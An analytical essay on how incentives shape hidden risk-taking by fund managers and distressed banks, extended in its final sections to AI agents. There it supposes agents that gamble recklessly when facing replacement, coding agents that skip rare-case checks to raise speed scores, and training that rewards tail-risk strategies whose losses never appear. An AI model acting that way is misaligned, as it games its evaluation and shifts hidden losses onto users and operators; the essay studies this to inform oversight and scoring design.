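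An earlier study of hedge funds, from 2001, found that the best performers reduced their risk and the worst hardly changed theirs. It relied on a commercial database to which funds report voluntarily, and funds sometimes withhold or smooth poor returns. The newer data are more trustworthy in that respect, although they mostly cover large funds. The effect is again modest. The standard deviation of monthly returns averaged 4%, and a drop from the top of the rankings to the bottom was associated with an increase of 0.2 percentage points.

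A hedge fund's operating terms affect how it responds to poor performance. Poorly performing funds raised volatility more when investors could withdraw their money within a month, and funds that borrowed responded less to poor performance, perhaps because their lenders were watching. *Tournament behavior in hedge funds* (2012) links less risk-shifting after poor results to large personal investments by managers and to high-water marks, which require a fund to recover past losses before its manager can earn another performance fee.

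Some mutual funds outside the United States also charge performance fees. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) studied 1,573 of them, based in Europe and offshore centres, between 2001 and 2010. Three-quarters had to beat a market benchmark, such as a share index, to earn the fee, and the others had to meet an absolute condition, such as a fixed rate of return. The paper estimates that in the average fund with a market benchmark, each extra dollar of return would add 8.5 cents to the current fee and, by enlarging the fund, 20.2 cents to fees in future years.

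Stronger short-term incentives led these funds to take more risk relative to their benchmarks, but only when they had little future income at stake. A one-standard-deviation increase in the short-term incentive raised benchmark-adjusted volatility by 0.065 standard deviations in funds with weak long-term incentives, but by only 0.005 in funds with strong ones. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino found no such pattern in funds with absolute conditions, and no clear effect on performance in either group. Both effects on volatility are small, but the difference between them suggests that managers with more future income at stake are less willing to take risks for a higher fee this year.

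### Volatility and hidden tail risk

Together, these studies are good evidence that fund managers adjust risk to suit their incentives. But whether trailing managers take more or less risk depends on the period, the contract, the manager's job security and the method of measurement, so the studies don't support a general rule that they take more. Most of the estimated changes in risk are also small compared with a fund's ordinary volatility.

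Most of the studies measure volatility, which is a poor guide to hidden tail risk. Suppose a trailing manager moves half of a fund from ordinary shares into the tail-risk strategy. Until the loss arrives, the fund's volatility will be half what it was, and a researcher will record the manager as more cautious. Even after a loss, a researcher can't use volatility to tell the tail-risk strategy from the lottery ticket, because their returns have the same spread.

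Data on holdings would solve this problem only if they included the positions that carry the tail risk. The database that Huang and colleagues used lists only the US shares a fund owns, and they filled in the rest of each portfolio with returns on cash and a bond index. A fund that had sold insurance against a crash would look the same as one that hadn't. Kempf and colleagues estimated each share's risk from its volatility in the first half of the year, which could be low for a share exposed to a disaster that had not yet happened. These methods would probably miss any hidden tail risks that trailing managers took, though this doesn't show that they took any.

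The hedge fund filings come closest to answering the question because they include borrowing and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Gadgil and Andrews found that the worst-performing fifth of funds increased their leverage by 10 percentage points more than other funds, apparently through positions that do not appear on their balance sheets. Those funds also traded less, and Gadgil and Andrews suggest that the funds may have moved into investments that are harder to sell. Leverage and hard-to-sell assets can both turn a moderate loss into a very large one. But they can also raise ordinary volatility, and the study did not measure how much the funds stood to lose in a crash.

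## Whether banks near insolvency gamble

The owners of a failing bank may have nothing left to lose, unlike a mutual fund manager who trails the rankings but still has a fund to run. If incentives determine how much risk people take, we should expect these owners to gamble.

Suppose two banks each owe 100, and each can take a bet that adds 20 or loses 30 with equal chance, for an average loss of 5. One bank has assets of 90 and the other has 110. The first bank's owners get nothing if it doesn't bet. If it does, the bank ends up with 110 or 60, and its owners get 10 or nothing. The table shows what owners and creditors can expect in each case.

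| Bank's assets | Owners if it waits | Owners if it bets | Creditors if it waits | Creditors if it bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 110 | 10 | 15 | 100 | 90 |

The weaker bank's bet is gambling for resurrection, because only a win can save the bank and its creditors pay for a loss. The stronger bank's owners also gain by betting, because a loss of 30 costs them only the 10 they have in the bank.

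The stronger bank's owners could prefer to wait if its future business is valuable enough. A bank's franchise value, or charter value, is the profit it can expect from its customers and its licence as long as it survives. If this value is V and the bank loses it on failure, waiting gives the owners 10 + V and betting gives them 15 + V/2, so waiting is better if V is more than 10.

Which bet suits a bank's owners depends on how close the bank is to insolvency. Leaving future business aside, the most the owners can lose is the bank's capital, the margin by which its assets exceed its debts. Owners with capital of less than 4 therefore prefer the tail-risk strategy to the steady one. If the bank's assets are 10 less than its debts, neither strategy can save it in one round, and only a long shot such as the lottery ticket is worth anything to the owners.

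The theory that banks near insolvency gamble dates to the 1970s, according to *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020). Jensen and Meckling showed in 1976 that the shareholders of a firm with debts have a reason to increase its risk. Merton had already compared a firm's shares to a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the firm's assets by paying off its debts, or walk away if the assets are worth less than the debts. Since they keep the gains and escape most of the losses, more volatile assets make the option more valuable.

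In 1977 Merton applied similar reasoning to deposit insurance. An insured bank can hand its assets to the insurer, which then pays the depositors in full. If all the creditors in the example are insured depositors, the weaker bank's bet raises the insurer's expected cost from 10 to 20. If the bank's premium doesn't depend on its risk, the bank pays nothing for that increase.

The theory also predicts that owners will resist reducing a bank's debts. If the weaker bank's owners put in 10 of their own money, its assets rise to 100 and the creditors receive the whole benefit. Researchers can test whether failing banks take more risk and avoid raising capital, as the theory predicts.

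### The savings and loan crisis

Much of the evidence for gambling comes from US savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Thrifts made mortgage loans of up to 30 years with money that depositors could withdraw at short notice. When interest rates rose sharply, thrifts had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages earned the same. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 118 thrifts failed from 1980 to 1982, compared with 143 in the previous 45 years.

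Regulators responded by giving the others time. Between 1980 and 1986 they cut the minimum capital requirement from about 5% of assets to almost nothing, and they let many insolvent thrifts stay open. New laws allowed thrifts to make a wider range of investments. Meanwhile, the number of examiners fell, and insurance premiums still did not vary with risk.

DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991), in *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, followed the 300 largest thrifts whose capital was below 5% of assets at the end of 1979. Ten years later, only 13% had survived and rebuilt their capital to that level. Regulators had closed 25%, another 30% had merged, and the rest were still open but short of capital.

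In 1979, statistical tests could not separate the thrifts that would recover from those that would not. By mid-1985 the two groups had diverged. Those that failed to recover held more land loans, non-residential loans and junk bonds, but these riskier assets didn't earn them significantly more income. They also relied more on large money-market deposits, which depositors tend to move when another institution offers a better rate. Retail deposits funded 54% of their assets, compared with 75% at the thrifts that recovered.

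These results fit the theory, but the study grouped thrifts by how they ended up, so some of the failures may reflect poor judgement or bad luck. Fraud also contributed to some failures. When regulators closed Vernon Savings and Loan in Texas in 1987, 96% of its loans were in default.

*Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* reports that the thrifts' insurer and its successor had recognised losses of more than $125 billion by early 1992. *Capital forbearance and thrifts* estimates that closing the weak thrifts promptly at the end of the 1970s would have cost significantly less than waiting did. Delay gave thrifts time to gamble, but it also let ordinary losses build up, so the extra cost can't all be attributed to gambling.

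### The value of future business

In an influential 1990 study, Keeley argued that growing competition had made US bank charters less valuable, which left owners with less to lose and encouraged them to take risks. Gan (2004) reports in *Banking market structure and financial stability* that later tests gave mixed results. Some confirmed the link, others found that it depended on the period, and one found that the choices of well-capitalised banks did not fit it.

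Part of the difficulty is measuring the value of a bank's future business. Researchers often estimated it by comparing the market value of the bank's assets with their book value. But the market value also includes the benefit of deposit insurance, which is worth more to banks that take more risk.

Gan found a better test in Texas, where oil prices collapsed in 1986 and a new federal tax law made property less attractive to investors. The resulting property crash wiped out thrifts' current profits for reasons outside their control. Gan estimated the value of each thrift's future business from its profitability in 1984 and the number of competitors in its town. She measured risk by direct investment in property and deposits raised through brokers, which managers choose more directly than bad loans, since bad loans come to light only afterwards.

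Thrifts with less valuable future business were more likely to increase their risk, and this link became stronger after the crash. Gan describes the thrifts' choices as "bang-bang", meaning they went to one extreme or the other. Those with good prospects played safe to survive, while those with poor prospects gambled.

The two-bank example shows how a crash can have this effect. Suppose regulators let the weaker bank stay open unless it loses the bet. Its future profits must first cover the missing 10, so if V is above 10, waiting leaves the owners with V − 10 and betting leaves them with V/2 + 5. Waiting is now better only if V is more than 30. A bank with V at 20 would play safe with assets of 110 but bet with assets of 90, while a bank with V at 40 would play safe in both cases.

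### Distressed banks that cut their risk

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on US commercial banks and found the opposite of what it predicts. They used the quarterly reports that every bank must file, covering 15,915 banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. Each period included a banking crisis.

A bank counted as distressed if it was in the lowest tenth for both its ratio of capital to assets and its Z-score. The Z-score is the bank's average return on assets plus its capital ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. It indicates how many standard deviations returns would have to fall below their average to wipe out the bank's capital. Distressed banks were over 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years, while the overall failure rate was about 2%.

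Ben-David and colleagues then compared distressed banks with other banks over the following year. Distressed banks were losing about 7% of their capital each quarter, so their capital ratios would have fallen if they had done nothing. Instead, the ratios rose by about 0.8 percentage points relative to other banks', except during the 2008 financial crisis, when the rise was smaller. In the earlier period, distressed banks cut their assets by 8.3%, their deposits by 9.3% and their dividends by 25.5% relative to other banks. They also raised new capital and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. A bank that wanted money for a gamble would probably have offered higher interest.

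Observable risk fell too. Distressed banks' earnings became less volatile, and in the earlier period their Z-scores more than doubled. Some of this improvement may have been automatic, because a bank can qualify as distressed after one very bad quarter, and its Z-score recovers once that quarter drops out of the calculation. The cuts in assets and dividends are stronger evidence, because banks have to decide to make them.

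Several factors could explain this caution. Depositors and other lenders can take their money out of a bank that looks unsafe, and customers may avoid it. The bank may still have valuable future business to lose. Its managers could lose their jobs and reputations, and they often have much of their own wealth in the bank, so they may want less risk than shareholders do. Regulators also put pressure on weak banks.

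A 1991 law, the FDIC Improvement Act, required regulators to restrict banks whose capital fell too low. Just after it passed, distressed banks rebuilt their capital over 50% faster than before, relative to healthy banks, but the difference had disappeared by 2005–2014. Distressed banks had also been rebuilding capital before 1991, and the results for the later period hold even when the banks that the law restricted are excluded. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that economic forces beyond formal rules encourage banks to reduce their debts.

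Supervisors may have more influence than that conclusion implies, because they can act against a bank before the legal restrictions apply. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors foresee most US bank failures and usually make the decision to close the bank. Where supervision was stricter during the 2008 crisis, troubled banks had to recognise more losses and closed sooner. According to slides from a Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute conference, *Supervision Matters* (2026), enforcement actions also limit both risk and payouts to shareholders.

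### Evidence that some banks gamble

Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012), in *On Risk, Leverage and Banks*, found instead that US banks between 1993 and 2010 had more volatile returns on assets after their share price fell or after they set aside unusually large reserves for bad loans. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, highly indebted banks responded more strongly to a fall in their share price.

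The study also found that shareholders valued extra risk only at very indebted banks. Among the more indebted half of the sample, riskier assets went with a higher market valuation once debts exceeded about 97% of assets, as the option theory predicts. But the share of insured deposits had no significant effect on risk, perhaps because supervision comes with the insurance.

The evidence that these banks chose to gamble is weaker. A bank that made bad loans years ago will report large and irregular losses as borrowers default, so its returns can become more volatile even if it makes no new bets. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that the study did not directly compare distressed banks with others.

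A government rescue limits a bank's losses, so banks that expect another one may take more risk even if they are no longer close to failure. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, studied the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), through which the US government invested in banks from 2008. They compared banks whose applications the government approved with banks it turned down, and accounted for differences in demand for loans. Approved banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. Most of this change took place within broad asset classes that the capital rules treated alike, so the banks looked safer than before when judged by their official capital ratios.

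Behr and Wang (2019), in *The (Un)Desired Effects of Government Bailouts*, found that the TARP banks most affected by the programme took more credit risk without becoming more profitable. Ben-David and colleagues' results hint at the same pattern. Among distressed banks, TARP recipients improved their Z-scores more than the others did, but a smaller share of their loans was being repaid on schedule.

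Del Viva, Kasanen and colleagues (2021), in *US government TARP bailout and bank lottery behavior*, used data from 1980 to 2014 to study shares that resemble lottery tickets, with frequent small losses and occasional large gains. They found that bank shares were more likely to behave this way after the bailout, and that large gains became more prominent relative to large losses. The study paid particular attention to 22 of the largest banks, according to *Risky business*, a summary from Esade, the university where two of the researchers work.

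However, lottery-like shares don't show that a bank is making long-shot bets. Limited liability limits shareholders' losses, so a share in a nearly insolvent bank can resemble a lottery ticket even if the bank's assets are as likely to fall as to rise. The expectation of a rescue could have the same effect. The study is therefore better evidence that shareholders benefit from protection against losses than that banks chose a particular kind of bet.

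### How both findings can be true

The studies' findings differ partly because they cover different institutions. The 1980s evidence for gambling comes from thrifts, many of which were no longer profitable and were lightly supervised, while Ben-David and colleagues studied commercial banks.

Average risk can also fall while a few banks gamble. If 90 out of 100 distressed banks cut their risk by 20% and the other ten double theirs, average risk falls by 8%. Direct property investment by urban Texas thrifts was similarly uneven. Between 1984 and 1987, it rose from 1% to 2.7% of assets on average, but only from 0.1% to 0.5% at the median thrift. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks probably gamble. In their earlier period, distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived, which would fit an attempt to raise money for risky investments.

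Other studies they review are also divided. After market turmoil in 2007, Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own shareholders and other large borrowers, which looks like gambling. About a third of the Italian banks with sharp drops in profits later recovered, and those banks had cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. US banks hurt by falling oil prices in 2014 reduced their debts.

Some risks may also have gone unmeasured. Ben-David and colleagues think it unlikely that distressed banks generally swapped visible risks for hidden ones, because the banks would also have had to hide those risks from the firms they dealt with. This argument is reasonable for large changes in lending but less convincing for rare losses that everyone underestimates. A hidden tail risk can even make a bank look safer by raising its Z-score, which has the same weakness as the volatility measures in the fund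 studies. If a bank sold insurance against a crash and the regular premiums halved the standard deviation of its returns, its Z-score would roughly double until the crash came.

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that a typical distressed bank gambles. A minority may still gamble, especially where future business is worth little and supervision is weak, and banks may be taking tail risks that the evidence doesn't capture.

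### AI agents with little left to lose

An AI agent can be in the same position as the weaker bank's owners if its budget cannot go below zero, its operator shuts down or replaces poor performers, and the operator or a third party bears the remaining losses. Suppose an agent trades with 100 of borrowed money and has 90 left. If its score is whatever remains after repaying the loan, with a minimum of zero, it faces the same choice as the bank, between 0 for waiting and 5 for betting.

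A replacement rule creates a slightly different incentive. Suppose the operator replaces every agent that has less than 100 at the end of the month, and an agent's score depends only on whether it stays. An agent with 110 is certain to stay if it waits but has only a 50% chance if it bets, so it waits. An agent with 90 is certain to be replaced if it waits, so it bets. It would be just as willing to take a bet that could lose 300 instead of 30 if someone else covered the difference. The rule therefore makes agents cautious when they are succeeding and reckless when they are failing, much as the crash did with Texas thrifts.

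Replacement can also favour gamblers through selection alone, because an agent with 90 stays only if it happened to bet and won. Researchers have begun to run experiments on a separate question, whether language models take more risk when they fall behind.

By default, an AI agent lacks several of the restraints that might explain why distressed banks are cautious:

- **Nervous lenders.** An agent usually has no depositors who can withdraw their money, although an exchange may close its positions.
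- **Personal stakes.** It has no savings in the business and no career to protect.
- **Future business.** If scoring stops at the end of a task, V is zero. A lasting public reputation, like the one in the AI-Work job market, gives an agent something to lose, but this won't restrain an agent whose reputation has already collapsed.
- **Outside supervision.** Bank examiners can force a bank to recognise losses and can close it. An AI agent may have nobody in that role except its operator.

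An AI agent may also be able to change its risk much faster than a bank. Gan notes that thrifts could change their risk only as quickly as they could sell assets or raise money. A trading agent can replace its whole portfolio in seconds, so an inspection every few months could easily miss a gamble.

The operator has some advantages over a bank supervisor, since it can record everything the agent does and stop it at any time. It has good reason to use these powers when it bears the losses itself. If the losses fall on a third party, the operator's incentives are closer to those of a bank's shareholders. Governments have tried to restrain shareholders by setting capital rules and making them liable for a failed bank's debts.

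## How a hidden tail risk passes for skill

The fund and bank studies measured risk largely by volatility, which a hidden tail risk can lower until the loss arrives. Meanwhile, the risk produces steady profits that investors may mistake for skill. The classic example in finance is selling insurance against a market crash.

This insurance usually takes the form of a put option, which gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike price, on a set date. Suppose a share costs 100 and its owner pays 1 for the right to sell it for 93 in two months. If the share is worth more than 93 on that date, the option expires worthless and its seller keeps the 1. If the share has fallen to 60, the seller has to buy it for 93 and loses 32 overall. In a calm market, someone who knows nothing about shares can collect such payments month after month.

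### A fund that sells crash insurance

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good this strategy can look. The fund started with $10 million and repeatedly sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with strike prices about 7% below the index. Lo used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 to calculate its results.

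| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund's first trade shows how it made money. In December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike price of 360 for about $1.06 million. A month later the index had risen to 419 and the puts had lost most of their value, which gave the fund a profit of $805,000, or 8.1% of its capital. If the index had instead fallen 20% from 387 by the time the puts expired in March, the fund would have lost about $10.5 million, more than all its capital. The index had fallen by about that much in a single day in October 1987.

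No fall of that size happened during the eight years. The closest was in 1998, when the fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September. It gained 27% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor who saw only these returns might have concluded that the manager was good at handling a crisis.

The Sharpe ratio (average return above a safe rate, divided by the spread of returns) reflects only past returns, so a loss that hasn't happened yet doesn't affect it. A strategy might earn 1% a month above the safe rate, with ordinary ups and downs of about 1%, but have a 1% chance each month of losing 99%. Before the crash, its Sharpe ratio is about 1 on monthly figures and 3.5 on annual ones, well above that of Lo's fund. Over the long run, its average return above the safe rate is zero, and so is its true Sharpe ratio. Lo warns that institutions that allocate money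 by measured risk can end up putting unusually large amounts into such funds.

### How long a record has to be

A strategy with a 1% chance of crashing each month has about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of going five years without a crash, and a 30% chance of going ten. An investor would have to watch it for about 25 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash.

A clean record is only weak evidence of skill. Suppose an investor thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or to be selling crash insurance, and that a skilled manager would always have a clean record. After five clean years, the investor should still see a 35% chance that the manager is selling hidden crash insurance. If nine in ten managers sell it, the chance is 83%.

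Estimating the probability of the crash from the record is even harder. If an event has probability p each year, an estimate of p from T years of data has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of √(p(1 − p)/T). Lo calculated that for an event with a 5% yearly chance, reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

Many fund managers will have left their jobs long before a hidden tail risk causes a loss. In the model from *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps*, option-like fees can lead managers to disregard the risk of sudden market falls, especially if they stay in the job for only a few years.

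### Copying a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2010) showed in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers with no ability can exploit any pay scheme meant to reward skill. An early version of their argument, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), describes an imaginary manager, Oz, who raises $100 million. Oz promises to beat one-year government debt, which pays 4%, by at least 10 percentage points.

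Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. He sells 111 options that each pay $1 million if it happens, at a fair price of $100,000 each. This raises about $11 million, and he puts the whole $111 million into government debt so that he can cover the payouts if the event happens.

Nine times in ten, Oz owes nothing and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise he pays out $111 million, leaving the investors with about $4.5 million of interest. He charges 2% of the fund each year and 20% of any return above the government rate, so a good first year earns him $4.3 million. Over five years he can expect to earn more than $19 million, and he has a 59% chance of finishing without a crash. The investors' average first-year return is about 4% before fees, roughly what government debt would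 have paid, and close to nothing after fees.

The method works for other records too. Suppose a skilled manager ends each year with x times what a benchmark investment would have produced, so x is 1.03 for a manager who beats the benchmark by 3%. A mimic, who copies this record without skill, starts with w and sells c options. Each option pays 1 with probability 1 − 1/x, so its fair price is 1 − 1/x. The mimic must have enough to pay every buyer, so w + c(1 − 1/x) = c, which gives c = xw.

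With probability 1/x, no payment falls due and the mimic has xw, exactly like the skilled manager. Otherwise the mimic has nothing. The average is xw × 1/x = w, so the mimic has added nothing to the benchmark return. The chance of keeping this up falls with the size of the return and the number of years:

| Yearly return above benchmark | Clean after 5 years | Clean after 10 years | Clean after 20 years |
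|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't improve an investor's chances of catching the mimic. The mimic can copy a 3% yearly return day by day, with a tiny chance of ruin each day, and still have a 74% chance of surviving ten years. Daily returns sharpened the volatility estimates in the mutual fund studies, but investors can learn little from them about a crash that hasn't happened.

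Foster and Young's theorem is that a mimic's expected fees, as a share of the fund's expected final value, are at least as high as a skilled manager's under any fee contract in which the manager never has to pay the investors. For example, if a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years makes $10 million in fees, a mimic with a fund of the same size has a 74% chance of making the same amount, and so expects at least $7.4 million. This is at least as large a share because the skilled manager's fund ends up worth 34% more than the mimic's on average.

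The proof assumes that the manager can sell as many options as the method requires at a fair price, and that the benchmark is either a safe asset or one whose returns vary smoothly enough to offer an option with the right probability. It also assumes that investors see the returns but not the positions, and leave their money in the fund. Trading costs and early withdrawals would make copying less profitable. But puts on the S&P 500 have often sold for more than a fair price, which makes selling them more profitable than the proof assumes.

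Foster and Young expect the business to attract mimics because entry is cheap and the fees are high. They compare it to a car market where every engine is in a locked box and anyone can build a car that runs very well for a while and then breaks down. Buyers would pay less for every car in that market, including the good ones.

### Why changing the pay doesn't separate them

Postponing the bonus doesn't stop a mimic from profiting. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund is paid only after ten years, and then gets 20% of whatever the fund has earned above its benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, a mimic who copies a return 3% a year above it has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million. A clawback, which lets investors reclaim earlier bonuses after a loss, has much the same weakness. The mimic keeps the bonuses if the crash doesn't come in time, and at worst ends up with nothing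 if it does.

Making managers invest their own money in the fund does little more to deter mimics. A mimic's stake has a 74% chance of ending up worth 34% more than it would have been in the benchmark, and a 26% chance of being wiped out. On average it earns the benchmark return, so the requirement costs a risk-neutral mimic nothing. A risk-averse mimic might copy a smaller return, or offset the exposure with private trades.

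Penalties are more promising in theory, but the manager has to set money aside to pay them. Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, illustrate the difficulty with a skilled manager who always earns 5% and a mimic who earns 5% with probability 1/1.05 and otherwise loses everything. Suppose the fee for a good year is $1 million, and each manager must put down a $20 million deposit that is forfeited after a loss. The skilled manager could have earned $1 million by investing the deposit, which cancels the fee. The mimic forfeits the deposit 4.8% of the time, for an average loss of $952,000, which equals the mimic's expected fees. Both managers therefore break even at $20 million, so any deposit large enough to deter the mimic also deters the skilled manager.

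Lagziel and Lehrer propose pooling the deposits and sharing them according to performance, so that worse managers compensate better ones. In a simple version with deposits of $30 million, the skilled manager gives up $1.5 million in returns but expects to win about $1.43 million from the mimic, and the $1 million fee more than covers the difference. The mimic stays out because it expects to lose $1.43 million and earn only $952,000 in fees.

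This is a real but narrow exception to the pessimistic result. It requires that no manager can more than double the money in a single period. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that without that limit, for some pairs of managers, no contract based on their returns can tell them apart. The scheme also needs someone skilled to take part, since two equally good mimics would each expect to break even against the other. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) takes a different approach to designing contracts, and some performance measures also resist manipulation.

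*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. Even that may not be enough. Lo describes a second fund that never sells options but trades shares to produce the same gains and losses. In one week, the price of a share it held dropped from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The trades reproduce the position of someone who has sold a two-year put with a strike price of $25, although they look like bargain hunting. An investor would have to recognise the pattern across 500 different shares.

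Official filings can leave similar gaps. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016) examined the reports that US hedge funds must give regulators and found that reports from funds that held options could fit a wide range of actual risk levels.

### Similar exposures in real hedge funds

Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, found that many hedge fund strategies involving shares had returns like those from selling puts on the market. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, point out that this test used puts with strike prices only 1% below the market. Such puts pay out after small falls as well as crashes, so they are a poor gauge of tail risk in particular.

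Jurek and Stafford worked out how an investor could have sold S&P 500 puts from 1996 to 2010 with enough leverage to match a broad hedge fund index's average return before fees. The puts had strike prices that were on average between 4% and 13% below the market. These strategies also matched the index's losses in 1998 and 2008 and its flat returns after the internet bubble burst. The timing of those losses is better evidence of similar risk than the average return, which matched by design.

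The evidence is mixed. Conventional models based on share prices and other market returns tracked the index's quarterly ups and downs more closely, and adding the put strategy to them did not reliably improve the fit. But those models explained no more than a third of the funds' average return above the safe rate, and most of the rest would have counted as skill.

Under conventional models, hedge funds appeared to have earned investors an extra 3% to 6% a year after fees. When Jurek and Stafford accounted for crash risk and for the share of their money that large endowments typically put into such funds, the extra return fell to between −2.5% and −0.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

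This evidence doesn't show that managers meant to deceive anyone. Some ordinary strategies carry the same exposure, such as betting that announced takeovers will go through, because more deals collapse when share prices fall. Typical funds also took much less risk than Lo's hypothetical fund, which used about three and a half times as much leverage as the portfolio Jurek and Stafford preferred as a match for the index.

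### Skipped checks and deferred inspections

Outside finance, an agent can build the same kind of record by skipping precautions against rare events. Each omission saves a little time or money, much as selling a put brings in a small payment, and if the event happens, the loss falls on whoever relies on the work. But Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes a market in which a manager can exchange a chosen chance of ruin for a matching gain. An agent that skips precautions can save only the time and money those precautions would have taken.

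A coding agent might complete ten tasks a day when it checks for rare cases, such as a lost connection halfway through a payment, and twelve when it doesn't. If the developer scores it on speed and a set of routine tests, skipping the checks raises its score. If each unchecked task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without one and a 61% chance of completing 500. Unlike a fund's losses, which show up in its own returns, a failure might not count against the agent, because faulty code can run for months before anything goes wrong.

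In other ways a coding agent's risk is easier to find than a fund's. A reviewer can notice that the check is missing, and a developer can test the program on rare cases, whereas an investor cannot cause a market crash to see how a fund performs. Running many copies of the agent also makes failures easier to spot. If a thousand copies each complete twelve unchecked tasks a day, the developer can expect about twelve serious failures from each day's work. But if the programs share a fault with the same trigger, such as a date that none of them can handle, there may be no failures until they all fail together, as in a market crash.

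A maintenance agent that puts off inspections resembles a seller of crash insurance. Suppose skipping inspections saves a factory $20,000 a month but creates a 1% monthly chance of a breakdown that costs $3 million. Breakdowns would then cost an average of $30,000 a month, more than the saving. Yet the agent has a 55% chance of getting through five years without a breakdown, in which case it will have saved $1.2 million.

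Wear makes a short record even more misleading. If the chance of a breakdown is 0.05% in the first month and rises by 0.05 percentage points each month, the agent has a 96% chance of a clean first year but only a 40% chance of five clean years. With a constant 1% monthly risk, the chance of a clean first year would be 89%.

The factory has information that an investor in a secretive fund lacks. Missed inspections leave gaps in the maintenance log, and worn machines often leak or vibrate before they fail. Engineers may also know from other sites how often neglected machines break down, so they can judge the risk without waiting for a breakdown. This information helps only if somebody checks it, because a score based on spending and breakdowns would still favour the agent that skipped the inspections.

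## Whether training and selection would produce tail-risk strategies in AI agents

Fund managers and bank owners know how they are paid and can work out which risks suit them. An AI agent may understand nothing about how it is scored, so the question is whether training or selection would make tail-risk strategies more common anyway. There is a strong reason to doubt this, because reinforcement learning raises an agent's average reward, and the steady strategy averages 5 a round while the tail-risk strategy averages 1.4. An agent trained on its true results should therefore learn the steady strategy even if it is indifferent to risk, since the average already includes the full loss of 40.

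The agent makes many attempts during training, which makes each kind of attempt more or less likely according to its advantage (its reward minus a baseline). *Gradient Coupling* (2025) proves that under GRPO, an action that raises the agent's chance of failure has a negative expected advantage, so training should discourage it. Some flawed actions still survived training. The proof also covers only actions that add risk without bringing a gain, whereas a tail-risk strategy brings a gain most of the time.

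Comparing attempts with each other doesn't by itself weaken the objection. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each attempt's reward depends only on that attempt, subtracting the group's average reward makes training less noisy without changing its average direction.

An agent also has to try a strategy before it can learn it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices against simulated rivals. Against a rival that kept undercutting them, a price war would have been profitable, but no model learned to wage one because the models rarely tried it. When the researchers forced price wars into training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so only in situations like those they had practised in. Similarly, an agent that never tries selling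 crash insurance won't learn to sell it, even if doing so would score well.

So competition can produce tail-risk strategies only if training or selection responds to something other than the true average. The data might omit the loss, or the scoring might shrink or discard it.

### Losses that are missing from training

A version of the tail-risk strategy with a rarer loss earns 6 in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and loses 4,000 in the other. It averages about 2 a round, well below the steady strategy's 5. If the agent tries it in 200 training episodes of one round each, there is an 82% chance (0.999^200) that the loss never occurs. In that case, the agent earns 6 a round from this strategy and 5 from the steady one, so training teaches it the worse strategy.

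In the other 18% of cases the loss occurs, usually once, and the 200 episodes average about −14. That is far below the strategy's true average, so training pushes the agent away from the strategy more strongly than it should. These errors cancel out across many training runs, which is why the objection is right about averages. But a developer releases only one agent, and if it makes ten runs and keeps the agent with the highest training score, the loss will almost certainly never have occurred in that agent's training.

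An agent would need about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of encountering the loss. Developers can run that many, but if the episodes replay the same period, they sample less than their number suggests. A million simulated trades set in the 1990s bull market that made Lo's imaginary fund look good would contain no more crashes than a thousand would. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the related point that agents trained specifically to avoid extreme losses have few observations of such losses to learn from.

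Simulated data can include crashes that are missing from historical data, but an agent also learns from the simulator's mistakes. *Deep Hedging* (2021) warns that an agent trained to offset the risks of a portfolio of options will also pursue any apparent free profit in the simulated prices. If crash insurance costs more than it pays out in the simulator, the agent has an incentive to sell it.

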